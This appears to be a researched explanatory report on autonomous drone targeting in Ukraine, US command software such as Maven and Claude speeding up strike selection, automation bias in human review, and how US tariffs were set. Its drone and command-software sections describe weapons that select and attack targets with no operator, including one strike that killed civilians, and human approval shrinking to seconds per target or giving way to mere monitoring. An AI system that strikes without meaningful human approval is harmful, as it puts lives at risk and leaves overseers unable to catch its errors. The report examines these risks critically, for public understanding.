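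New equipment causes a slower decline in recognition. The software learned from pictures of vehicles as they looked at the time, but crews keep adding cages, nets and extra armour. A tank with a metal roof may no longer score high enough to count as a tank. Developers have to keep retraining the software on new pictures, and its results get worse between updates. To address this, the Russian drone company Kronshtadt has built Mushtra-E, which retrains recognition software on images from the user's own drones. However, Kronshtadt has a poor record of delivering what it promises.

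A drone can lock on to the right target and still miss it. Footage from January 2024 shows a Russian Lancet-3 drone locking on to an armoured vehicle, then swerving at the last moment into a pile of debris.

### Ten drones near Bakhmut

The best-known claim that drones have killed people without human approval comes from a single interview with Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who heads the drone manufacturer Aero Center. In June 2026, New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* reported his account of a Ukrainian test from two years earlier.

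According to Kokhanovskyy, Ukrainians sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut in "Terminator" mode. The drones flew to a set area, searched it and attacked whatever they found. They sent back no video, and nobody could call them off. Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." Operators later sent piloted drones to inspect the area and concluded that the test had killed "a couple of soldiers" and destroyed a truck.

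Other outlets then repeated the story, which can make it look better supported than it is. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) wrote that the manufacturer had "confirmed" the deaths, but he was the source of the claim. The evidence is also indirect, since no one watched the drones attack. Artillery or a piloted drone could have killed soldiers in the same area. McAuliffe questions whether the drones selected their own targets, because some reports describe the drones as pre-programmed.

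Kokhanovskyy has a commercial interest too. He is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones and wants Ukraine to relax its rules on autonomous strikes. Still, his account is technically plausible. The people who launched the drones had decided that everything in the area was a target, so the drones didn't have to tell soldiers from civilians or Russians from Ukrainians. This made target recognition much easier, but the drones would also have attacked anyone else there.

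### Ukraine's rule on the final decision

The test was reportedly never repeated because Ukraine's rules require a person to make the final decision to strike. Danylo Polozhukhno, a major in a drone regiment quoted by the Ukrainian news site 24 Kanal, says his soldiers use systems that lock on to targets and fly the last few metres on their own, but not drones that select and attack targets without an operator. Kokhanovskyy's new interceptors also need a person's approval at the last step.

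Neither 24 Kanal nor Small Wars Journal cites a law or a military order, so the rule's exact wording and any exceptions are unclear. The tests in Crimea suggest that exceptions exist. Fedorov said that Ukraine's forces were testing AI systems there that select targets independently, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation. The targets were fuel stores and military equipment, and nobody has reported any deaths. The rule may exempt tests or strikes on equipment, or the ministry may have waived it.

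The ministry said in September that a human makes the decision to use the technology. That could equally describe a pilot who approves each target or a soldier who launches a drone and lets the software find one.

### The V2U and the petrol station

Russian V2U drones that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 carried modems for the mobile phone network. Those from October and November had no modem or other communication equipment, according to CSIS. The lack of this equipment is the best evidence that the V2U works without an operator, and it means that no one can approve or stop the attack once the drone is in the air.

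A drone without a modem may be choosing its own target, or it may be flying to fixed coordinates. The evidence that the V2U chooses targets comes from its computer, which reportedly runs an object-detection program called YOLOv5, and from its behaviour. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. CSIS treats this as a decision made by the drones as a group. However, V2Us still carried modems a month or two later, so an operator may have been involved. CSIS also reports that Russia has kept developing the V2U despite civilian casualties.

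V2U drones may recognise one another by the colours painted on their wings, but CSIS presents this as an inference. Claims that the colours also set the order of attack go beyond its evidence.

If the drones attack in a set order, such as red, then blue, then yellow, that order would break down when cloud or darkness kept them from seeing one another. If red crashed unseen, blue could keep waiting for it to attack. If blue wrongly registered red as crashed, both could dive at the same target.

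A strike on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 is better documented. Russian operators sent about six Molniyas towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front. The drones had cameras but no antennas to contact an operator, and Ukrainian air defence detected no radio signals from them. Investigators found small, unencrypted Nvidia computers in the wreckage, so they could read the stored terrain pictures and the code listing the kinds of object to attack, which probably included propane tanks. These files are much stronger evidence of target selection than a missing modem.

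One of the drones hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the strike the first documented case of a fully autonomous Russian drone killing civilians. McAuliffe describes the drone as partially autonomous because people chose the general area. They agree on what happened but disagree about whether choosing a petrol station counts as choosing a target.

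The evidence is incomplete. It comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, and Meduza notes that the New York Times article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The deaths also differ from the recognition errors in the 1,000-object example. The software may have identified the tanks correctly, but the drone failed to clear a building on the way. A pilot watching the video might have steered around the building or broken off the attack.

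### A Swedish test with a human-drawn map

A person can also let the software choose the target but restrict where it may look. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, September 2026) reports a test in which a Swedish drone selected and bombed a target while relying on a map that a human had drawn. The map is an advance limit, a restriction that someone sets before switching the system on.

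Such a map can greatly reduce mistakes. If it covers only a field full of enemy vehicles, most of the software's alarms will be correct because targets are common there. But the person who draws the map has to know what is in the field, and that knowledge can be out of date by the time the drone arrives. The drone also needs to know its own position. If its navigation is off by 300 metres, it will search 300 metres outside the boundary without detecting the error.

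One successful strike is weak evidence that the software is reliable, because even a program that succeeds only 32% of the time could pass a single trial.

### What a drone can do when the link is cut

Supporters of autonomous targeting argue that jamming leaves no alternative, because a drone that loses its radio link must either choose a target itself or fail. Both armies jam the front so heavily that many radio-controlled drones fail before they reach a target. Operators are also in danger, and a drone without a radio link doesn't reveal where its operator is. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion article, reports that one Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70% of its drone operators in a week.

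The drone can usually turn back instead, or continue to a target that a person has already approved. In November 2025, a Ukrainian drone lost its link and then hit a Russian tank that a human had picked. The six drones on their way to the supply depot are in a similar position. Their commander approved the depot before take-off, so they have to recognise it but not choose it.

Armies can also protect the link. Fibre-optic drones trail a cable that nobody can jam, although it adds weight and limits their range. Russia has also used mesh networks.

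The argument for autonomy is stronger when jamming starts early in the flight. A Ukrainian manufacturer complained in 2024 that Russia was placing its jammers along the front line instead of near the targets, which made it hard to stay connected after launch. The pilot may not have seen a target to lock on to by then. If the drone is searching for a vehicle that nobody has spotted yet, the choice is between autonomy and failure. But failure may only mean losing a cheap drone, which a commander can accept much more easily on a quiet day than when an assault is about to reach her trenches.

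The argument doesn't work well for Zaporizhzhia. The petrol station's propane tanks don't move, so Russian operators could have marked them on a picture before launch and had the drone look for that exact spot. Jamming explains why the drone had to fly without a pilot, but not why the software had to pick the target.

### Is human approval coming to an end?

Colonel Serhii Minaiev, who commands Zaporizhzhia's air defence, said after the July strike that "machines are making decisions to strike". The Cipher Brief argues that armies may keep human approval in name after it has stopped meaning much. An operator with 30 alarms to check in ten minutes has 20 seconds for each one. If she starts approving them automatically, the army still has a human in the loop, but she no longer catches the false alarms.

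The Institute for the Study of War argued in June 2025 that talk of an AI drone revolution was premature, since neither side was using such drones at scale. That is now out of date for last-mile guidance, but the institute's doubts about independent targeting remain more accurate, partly because the evidence often doesn't support manufacturers' claims. ZALA, for instance, said its Lancet drones had hit fast Ukrainian sea drones, which seemed to indicate autonomous guidance in the final approach. Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage told CSIS that the flight path looked more like human steering. Kronshtadt has promoted drone swarms since 2021, but CSIS found no evidence that anyone has used them in combat.

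People probably still choose the target in the great majority of drone strikes, but autonomous targeting has gone from one unverified test in 2024 to waves of drones over a city in 2026. It could also spread without outsiders noticing. Hindustan Times points out that a drone that follows a marked target and one that picks its own can have the same airframe, camera and computer. An army could switch from one to the other with a software update, and investigators might find out only if they recovered a readable computer from the wreckage.

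## How command software does the work of a staff, and what its supervisors can check

An operator may check alarms from only a few drones, but her headquarters receives reports from every drone, satellite and radar in the region, and its staff has to work out which targets matter and what to attack them with. The US military now does much of this work with the Maven Smart System, decision-support software built mainly by the data company Palantir. Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* puts the current number at roughly 80,000, but this relies on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

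### One target's path through Maven

Suppose a satellite photographs a truck-mounted missile launcher at the edge of a town. The picture reaches Maven along with drone video, radar images, intercepted signals and documents. In 2024, US Central Command's version drew on 179 sources. Analysts used to collect this material from separate systems, sometimes as printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the project, says analysts spent 97% of their time gathering the data and 3% analysing it. He is surely rounding, but that imbalance is why the armed forces wanted the software.

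Maven's image-recognition software then draws a yellow box around the launcher. Before Maven, a person had to spot launchers, and drones over Iraq and Afghanistan recorded more video than analysts could watch. An analyst still has to confirm the label to weed out false alarms.

Next, the staff decides whether the launcher is a lawful target and how urgent it is. Maven holds the list of candidate targets. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can also search thousands of detections for patterns and suggest what to do about them.

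Maven then ranks the aircraft or artillery that could hit the launcher, using constraints such as distance, fuel and time to strike. Planners used to work this out by contacting the units, and for air strikes they largely still do. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes a 72-hour air planning cycle in which planners at an operations centre match each target to a flying unit. If the planners or the unit think a target needs an unusual weapon, they discuss it until they agree. The discussion is meant to settle the weapon, but it also shows the target to someone who did not choose it.

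Maven then sends the request up the chain of command. Once a commander approves it, the software sends the artillery's own computers the target's details and the order to fire. Analysts later use Maven to examine the damage. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says this work used to run through eight or nine systems, with people "literally moving detections left and right".

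Moving information by hand causes mistakes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give the example of a target that the staff has moved to the no-strike list, which names the places that forces must not attack. A planner with an outdated spreadsheet could still send an aircraft to bomb it. In a single shared system, everyone gets the change at once.

A new mistake also reaches everyone at once. If someone enters the wrong coordinates for the launcher, every screen shows them, and there is no clerk at the next terminal to notice that they fall on a row of houses. The old handovers introduced some errors and caught others, but it is hard to tell which happened more often, because an error that a clerk corrects in passing rarely leaves a record.

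### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The best-known measure of Maven's effect comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq invasion's cell, which had more than 2,000 staff. Many consider the 2003 cell the most efficient in US military history.

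The soldiers in Scarlet Dragon had easier conditions, though. They started with simulations and ended by firing live rounds at practice targets, while the 2003 cell worked in a real war. They also had the software's developers on hand to change and retest it every 90 days, and the developers could improve an algorithm when soldiers noticed it performing worse in different weather. Probasco withheld operational details because Maven is still in use, so outsiders can't easily compare how many wrong targets each cell approved.

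The result was a hundredfold cut in the number of people doing the targeting. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) misquotes it as a hundredfold cut in the time targeting takes. If 20 people produce what 2,000 used to, each is responsible for a hundred times as many targets. Army leaders hope to go further and have firing units choose or dismiss 1,000 targets an hour.

The United States has since used Maven in its 2026 war with Iran. According to CSIS, the system helped it strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, counts more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. He also cites an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, as saying that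 image recognition had raised the number of targets the military could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude, a language model from Anthropic, raised it to 5,000. The official's figures describe capacity, and the average number of actual strikes was far lower.

Steckler finds that Maven made US strikes faster and more numerous without bringing strategic success. He compares the bombing of Iran with the Vietnam War, where the number of sorties and bombs was a notoriously poor measure of progress. Maven may still have done its own task well. Software can help find every launcher in a country, but destroying them may not make the enemy give in. The number of targets struck is therefore weak evidence that faster targeting is worth having.

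Shereshevsky (2026) argues in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that faster targeting could also do harm when every target is lawful. The laws of war permit attacks on military targets but don't require them, and armies have always left many alone, partly because they lacked the capacity to attack them all. In his illustration, a human team identifies 100 targets a year, while an AI system identifies 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year. If commanders attack everything on the longer list, destruction can grow enormously without anyone breaking the law.

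Shereshevsky acknowledges that this argument is theoretical, and that a state set on widespread destruction might pursue it with human staff alone. The 13,000 targets in Iran fit his argument, but we can't tell from that number how many the United States would have struck with a slower staff.

### Machine plans against human plans

A staff has to plan attacks as well as find targets. In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments, called DASH, to test whether software could do this planning. The Air Force reported that in the first experiment, software made planning seven times faster and made no more mistakes than people did.

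In the second, people and software had to match aircraft and weapons to a set of targets. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that the human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds. The software was roughly 400 times faster per plan, but some of its plans would not have worked, and the errors were subtle. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* gives the example of a plan that proposed infrared-guided weapons without properly accounting for the weather. A reviewer would have to know how cloud affects those weapons to spot the error.

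The official account was more favorable, as The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* also notes. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that the software was about as accurate as people, and that changing one algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

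If 70% of 6,000 solutions are valid, 1,800 are not, and even at 90%, 600 are not. Nobody needs 300 solutions to one problem, so a commander would ignore most of them, but somebody still has to pick the good ones. An expert who could find the weather mistake in three plans cannot read 300, so another program would probably do the first sorting.

*Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force article by Henley, reports that in the third experiment American, Canadian and British personnel took about 19 minutes to produce plans, 48% of which were workable. Software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were workable.

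However, this compares the best of several tools with typical human performance. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), Colonel John Ohlund, the officer in charge, also said that the organisers had deliberately put participants under stress and set problems outside their normal training. One airman with two years' training had no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of background beforehand, and people forgot some of it under pressure.

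Before timing began, the best tool's developers had reworked every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form the software could use, so its 97% is partly the result of human staff work. The simulation also did not fully include weather, the cause of the infrared mistake in the previous experiment, so organisers added effects such as airfield closures by hand. The tools may have improved, but this was a poor test of whether they could handle cloud.

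Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating options is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out. The conditions favored the software, but real staffs also face unfamiliar problems under stress, and a tool that keeps all 20 pages in memory would help them.

### Thirty-six seconds for each target

Suppose a command system sends 2,000 proposals an hour to 20 reviewers. Each reviewer gets 100 of them, so she has 36 seconds for each proposal if she never takes a break. If the rules require two people to look at every proposal, the time falls to 18 seconds.

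In 36 seconds, a reviewer can confirm that the yellow box contains a launcher and glance at the map. She probably can't reach the unit that first reported it, or find out whether a family has moved into the building next door. To give each proposal five minutes, the headquarters would need 167 reviewers. With 20, it would have to cut proposals to 240 an hour.

The table applies the same arithmetic to the American figures, assuming that 20 reviewers are on duty at all times.

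| Pace | Time per target |
|---|---|
| First day of strikes on Iran: 1,000 targets in 24 hours | 29 minutes |
| Capacity claimed after adding Claude: 5,000 a day | 6 minutes |
| The US Army's goal: 1,000 decisions an hour | 72 seconds |
| The example above: 2,000 proposals an hour | 36 seconds |

The pace in Iran therefore did not by itself rule out careful review. The actual time per target could have been much shorter, since staff also review the proposals they reject and targets tend to arrive in bursts, or longer if there were more than 20 reviewers. The Army's goal is more worrying because no plausible shift pattern would extend 72 seconds enough for a thorough investigation.

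A similar question has come up over Gaza, where Israel used a system called Lavender to search databases of suspected combatants. Early reports said operators had only seconds to decide on a strike. Kahn and colleagues think these reports were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had agreed to accept. If so, whoever set that level may have influenced more strikes than anyone who approved them individually.

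The 20 reviewers could concentrate on the riskiest proposals. If they spend five minutes on each of 200, they have just under seven seconds for each of the other 1,800. But they would need the software to pick out the 200, even though they are supposed to be checking its judgement.

An approval works as a check only if the reviewer would refuse when the proposal is wrong. Under time pressure, she mostly sees the evidence the software selected. If that evidence omits a report that the launcher is a decoy, the proposal looks as sound as any other. Refusing also takes longer than approving, because she has to find a reason while the queue grows. After 500 sound proposals in a row, she will expect the next one to be sound. The log will record 2,000 human approvals whether or not she examined the proposals.

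*Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, an essay from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a minimum of five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack, except for defences against incoming munitions. The figure comes partly from studies of drivers taking back control of automated cars. Drivers needed at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of the situation, and their understanding kept improving until about seven seconds.

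Five seconds is a sensible minimum for taking in what is on a screen, but it would do little about the volume of proposals. Even a reviewer with 36 seconds can't establish where the information came from.

### Do people trust the machine too much?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. The standard military example comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In March, an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both crew members. The system had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radar. In April, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

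An essay by Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that the operator in the Tornado case was nominally in control but really a witness, with less than ten seconds between detection and impact. The essay is advocacy, not an accident inquiry, so the exact time is uncertain. If the operator had only seconds, trust in the machine may not have been the main problem. Someone who sees a missile coming towards her on the display and has nothing to check it against might fire even if she doubts the system.

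Experiments can separate trust from lack of time by giving people wrong advice and a chance to reject it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified a military target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Researchers could therefore see who abandoned a right answer on a machine's advice, and who showed the opposite fault, algorithm aversion, by rejecting a machine's advice even when it was right.

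People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Automation bias was strongest among those who knew a little, and it levelled off among those who knew the most. A short training course could therefore worsen this bias if it gives reviewers confidence in the software before they understand how it fails.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets from West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the nine-country sample. The cadets were less than half as likely to follow mistaken advice and scored nearly twice as high on knowledge of AI, according to Defense One (2026).

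That is encouraging, but the cadets were volunteers who completed a 12-minute survey for a tiny amount of course credit, and fewer than half of those invited took part. They may behave differently as officers at the end of a night shift. Kahn and colleagues also say they cannot prove that training caused the difference.

A study with serving personnel found the opposite of automation bias. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Shereshevsky and two colleagues built a close replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments on it. The 2,015 participants were all from the Israeli military, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if the strike was likely to cause heavy collateral damage.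 More detailed information removed the difference.

This is the most realistic of the experiments, and it gives some reason to doubt that soldiers will approve whatever a computer proposes. But a reviewer who distrusts software in general can still miss the one proposal with the wrong coordinates. More detail made participants more willing to approve, which is an improvement only if the target is right. Weighing a single strike with heavy civilian losses is also different from clearing a hundred proposals in an hour.

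Civilian research suggests that these conditions matter a great deal. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays for small tasks, and asked them about matters they had no stake in, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did their own real work, the evidence of bias was much weaker or absent. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to check. A military reviewer has expertise and a strong incentive to check, but if she is rushing through a queue, she may still resemble the online workers in one way, by trying to finish as many tasks as possible.

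Better software can make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose 2% of the 2,000 proposals are wrong and reviewers catch half of those, so 20 get through. If engineers then halve the error rate to 1%, but the reviewers relax and catch only a quarter of the errors, 15 still get through. The number of wrongful strikes falls by only a quarter, even though the software makes half as many errors.

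### What tired people get wrong

Defenders of command software can point out that human staffs have made terrible mistakes without it. NATO mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention both as failures that happened despite large staffs and rigorous procedures.

People also overrule machines that are right, so a reviewer who distrusts the software is not automatically safer. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

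Software can also check for reasons not to strike. A strike in the Iranian city of Minab, which hit an elementary school beside a naval base and killed an estimated 120 children, shows the need for such checks. In NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, targeting experts suggest that an automated check against public sites such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to review. The report does not say whether software had proposed the Minab target.

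Such a check could make good use of the reviewers' time. Suppose 10 of the 2,000 proposals would endanger a school or hospital, and the software flags nine of them along with 2% of the rest. The 20 reviewers would then have about 49 flagged proposals. If each gets ten minutes from one reviewer, that takes about 25 minutes of every reviewer's hour. Nine of the ten dangerous proposals would get a careful review, although the time for each unflagged proposal would fall from 36 seconds to about 22, and one dangerous proposal would still be among them.

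The map has to show the school and come from a different source than the target list. If both rely on the same outdated survey, the check will confirm the mistake.

The headquarters must also be willing to spend time on the flagged cases. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that when software produces a plan in minutes, a staff can use the time saved to act sooner or to review the plan longer. They see a risk that leaders will cut people and time instead, and that officers will stop cross-checking because they assume the system has already done it. The case for command software as a safeguard is convincing only where a commander protects review time, and the Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour favors speed over review.

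### From approving to monitoring

The Pentagon's own plans could weaken the reviewer's position further. In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine without announcing it. According to the Bloomberg report, the doctrine says that a human initiates actions in current systems, and it envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". This would move people from in the loop to on the loop. The doctrine adds that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems.

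It also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official's statement is compatible with the doctrine if the official was describing current practice and the doctrine describes a possible future.

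The change would matter most when reviewers fall behind. Suppose a reviewer gets through only 60 of her 100 proposals in an hour. If each strike needs her approval, the other 40 have to wait, but if she is only monitoring, they go ahead unreviewed.

Current rules depend heavily on formal human approval. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, point out that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover software that recommends targets or ranks courses of action. They argue that this gap rests on a flawed presumption about how much human judgement such systems preserve. A system like Maven can avoid the senior review required for new autonomous weapons as long as a person approves each strike, even if that person has only 36 seconds to decide.

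## How a tariff is set and collected, and which steps software performs

The US government took 133 days to decide on the tariffs it imposed over forced labour in July 2026, while a reviewer of strike proposals may have 36 seconds for each one. During those 133 days, officials had to investigate 60 countries, set the rates and hear objections. The government then gave importers about seven hours' notice, and customs officers had to collect the money.

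Software makes few of the decisions in this process but does much of the work that follows. The table lists the steps in the United States, with times from the 2025 and 2026 tariffs. An "entry" is the importer's declaration of a shipment's contents, origin and value.

| Step | Who decides | Time | What software does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | President and trade officials, subject to the courts | Days under emergency law, months with an investigation | No documented part in the choice |
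| Rate | President or US Trade Representative | Days to months | Arithmetic on trade figures |
| Product list | Trade officials | Part of the same period | Looks up trade by product code |
| Official notice | President or US Trade Representative | Seven hours from announcement to effect in July 2026 | Distributes filing instructions |
| Customs entry | Importer declares, customs can correct | Deposit on arrival, final bill often months later | Accepts the entry and calculates the duty |
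| Evasion check | Customs officers | Weeks to years | Scores shipments and compares scans with paperwork |
| Refund | Courts, then customs | More than eight months so far | Removes the unlawful duty and recalculates |

### Finding a law that allows the tariff

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to tax imports, and Congress has handed parts of that power to the president through several laws. Each law has its own conditions, so officials need to choose which law to use before they announce a rate.

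In 2025, President Trump used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law for national emergencies, to impose tariffs without an investigation or a vote. He first declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits. The American Society of International Law lists rates of up to 25% on Canada and Mexico, up to 145% on certain Chinese goods, and a baseline of 10% on all countries.

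The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 on 20 February 2026 that the emergency law does not authorise tariffs (Hickey, 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*). The ruling came more than ten months after Trump announced the broadest of these tariffs, and the government later estimated that it owed importers about $166 billion. The emergency law had removed the delay before the tariffs, but courts still reviewed them after importers had paid.

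Within days, the administration had a replacement, a 10% worldwide tariff under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. Brookings' *From rules to discretion* describes the trade-off between the available laws. Section 122 is fast, but it can't set different rates for different countries, and its tariffs expire after 150 days. Section 301 of the same act is slower because it requires an investigation, but its tariffs can last much longer.

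Section 122 also applies only when the country has "large and serious" balance-of-payments deficits. According to Mondaq's *Tariff Recovery Litigation* (2026), a divided trade court held on 7 May that the modern deficits the government cited were not the kind Congress meant in 1974. An appeals court suspended that ruling because it "may be incorrect", so the tariff ran its full 150 days. A language model could have found the relevant passages in seconds, but the uncertainty would have remained because the judges who read the same passages disagreed.

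Brookings estimates that the average US tariff rate rose from 2.6% in January 2025 to 13.4% a year later. After the government lost the case, the rate under the replacement tariff was 9.1%, so much of the increase remained.

### How China's rate came to 34%

The emergency law set out no method for calculating a rate, so officials could devise their own. On 2 April 2025, Trump announced "reciprocal" tariffs that were supposed to counter each country's barriers to American goods. Measuring those barriers directly would have required studying thousands of taxes, quotas and regulations. Instead, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), which runs trade negotiations and investigations, published a formula based on the trade deficit, the amount by which imports exceed exports.

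The formula gives the tariff that would shrink imports from a country until they equal exports to it:

tariff = (imports − exports) ÷ (price response × pass-through × imports)

The price response is how strongly buyers react when imports become more expensive. USTR set it at 4, so a 1% rise in price cuts imports by 4%. Pass-through is the share of a tariff that shows up in import prices. USTR set it at 0.25, so a 10% tariff raises prices by 2.5%. Since 4 times 0.25 is 1, the formula reduces to the deficit divided by imports.

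In 2024, the United States imported about $439 billion of goods from China and had a trade deficit with China of about $295 billion. Dividing the deficit by the imports gives 67%. Trump presented this as the tariff China was effectively charging, then halved it to get a US tariff of 34%.

The result depends heavily on the pass-through. If importers pay the whole tariff (a pass-through of 1), a 10% tariff cuts imports by 40% instead of 10%, and a tariff of about 17% is enough to cut them by 67%. Halving that tariff gives about 8%, which is below the 10% minimum that Trump set for every country, so China's rate would have been 10% instead of 34%.

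Kevin Corinth and Stan Veuger, economists at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, raised this objection within days. Research on the 2018 and 2019 tariffs supports them, because it found that importers paid nearly the full amount. A pass-through of 0.25 is closer to the effect on shop prices, which rise less when retailers absorb part of the cost.

Correcting the number would not have made the formula a measure of trade barriers. A country can run a trade surplus with the United States because it grows coffee, and the United States can run one with Britain even if Britain has not opened its markets further. The formula produced no tariff for Britain, but Britain still received the 10% minimum.

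### Did a chatbot write the formula?

Soon after the announcement, people asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok for an easy way to set tariffs that would even out trade deficits. The chatbots suggested much the same calculation, and some commentators concluded that the White House had let one of them design its policy. The White House disputed that its rates came from a crude division and pointed to USTR's formula. The formula reduces to the same division, so it was an unconvincing defence of the arithmetic, but this doesn't show that a chatbot supplied the formula.

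Dividing a deficit by imports is an obvious answer to the question people typed in. Several chatbots from different companies gave it, which suggests that the idea is common and not specific to one program. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 10% chance that officials took the formula from a chatbot. If a chatbot would suggest it 90% of the time, and officials working alone would arrive at it 50% of the time, seeing the formula should raise that estimate to only about 17%.

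The best-known suggestion that a government let AI choose a tariff rate remains unconfirmed. Drafts, chat logs or a witness would be much better evidence than what is available now. Even if an official consulted a chatbot, Trump had the authority to set the rates. He used it again a week later, when he paused most of the higher rates after markets fell.

The pass-through error offers a clearer lesson about automating this step. An economist could make the same error by hand, in a spreadsheet or with a chatbot. Outside economists found it within days, but the emergency law did not require anyone to show them the formula before the tariffs took effect.

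### Two investigations, one much faster

Section 301 requires officials to set out their reasoning before they impose a tariff. Holland & Knight's *And The (Tariff) Beat Goes On* (2026) gives the dates for the forced-labour tariffs. USTR opened the investigation on 12 March 2026. On 2 June, it found that the way all 60 countries dealt with imports made by forced labour justified action. It published its proposed tariffs on 5 June, took written comments until 6 July and held hearings from 7 to 9 July. The final decision came on 23 July at about 5 p.m. The tariffs took effect at 12:01 the next morning, when the Section 122 tariff expired.

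The investigation therefore took the first 82 days, and another 34 passed between the published proposal and the end of the hearings. USTR then took two weeks to settle the final version. It had received more than 1,600 comments, and at 15 minutes each, reading them would take about 400 hours, or a week for ten people. Software that summarised them could save most of that week, but companies would still need time to work out how the proposal would affect them and write to the government.

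A second investigation, which began a day earlier on 11 March, examined whether foreign governments were propping up more factory capacity than a free market would support. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *U.S. Trade Representative Issues Determination In Structural Excess Capacity Investigations* (2026) reports 1,070 comments and nearly 140 witnesses, so there was no more to read than in the forced-labour case. Yet USTR didn't announce its findings until November. According to Wiley Rein's *USTR Announces Affirmative Section 301 Determinations And Proposes New Tariffs* (2026), comments on the proposed tariffs are due on 5 January 2027 and the hearing starts on 25 January, 320 days after the investigation began.

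The analysis probably accounts for some of the difference. An official can find out whether a country bans imports made with forced labour by reading its laws. To estimate how many steel mills the country would have without subsidies, she needs data on costs, loans and demand, and a way to model the unsubsidised market. USTR also wrote a separate report on each of the 14 economies it found at fault. Better software could speed up this work.

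Timing also mattered, because the forced-labour case had to end before the 150 days ran out. It ended just in time. The capacity case had no comparable deadline, although officials were also negotiating with many of the countries involved.

Analysis may not have determined the rates in either case. Mondaq's *Trade Alert* (2026) notes that the forced-labour rates, 10% or 12.5%, matched or nearly matched the Section 122 rate they replaced. This suggests that the administration had a tariff level in mind and used the investigation to give it a firmer legal basis. In the capacity case, the proposed maximums include 15% for the European Union, 25% for India and 35% for Vietnam. Wiley Rein notes that many of the proposed rates reflect existing trade deals, and that USTR may raise some of them if talks go badly. Because the rates are partly bargaining positions, a program that calculated the damage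 from subsidies perfectly would not produce them.

Importers are already challenging the forced-labour tariffs in court, and any Section 301 action ends after four years unless someone asks to continue it.

### How the European Union retaliates

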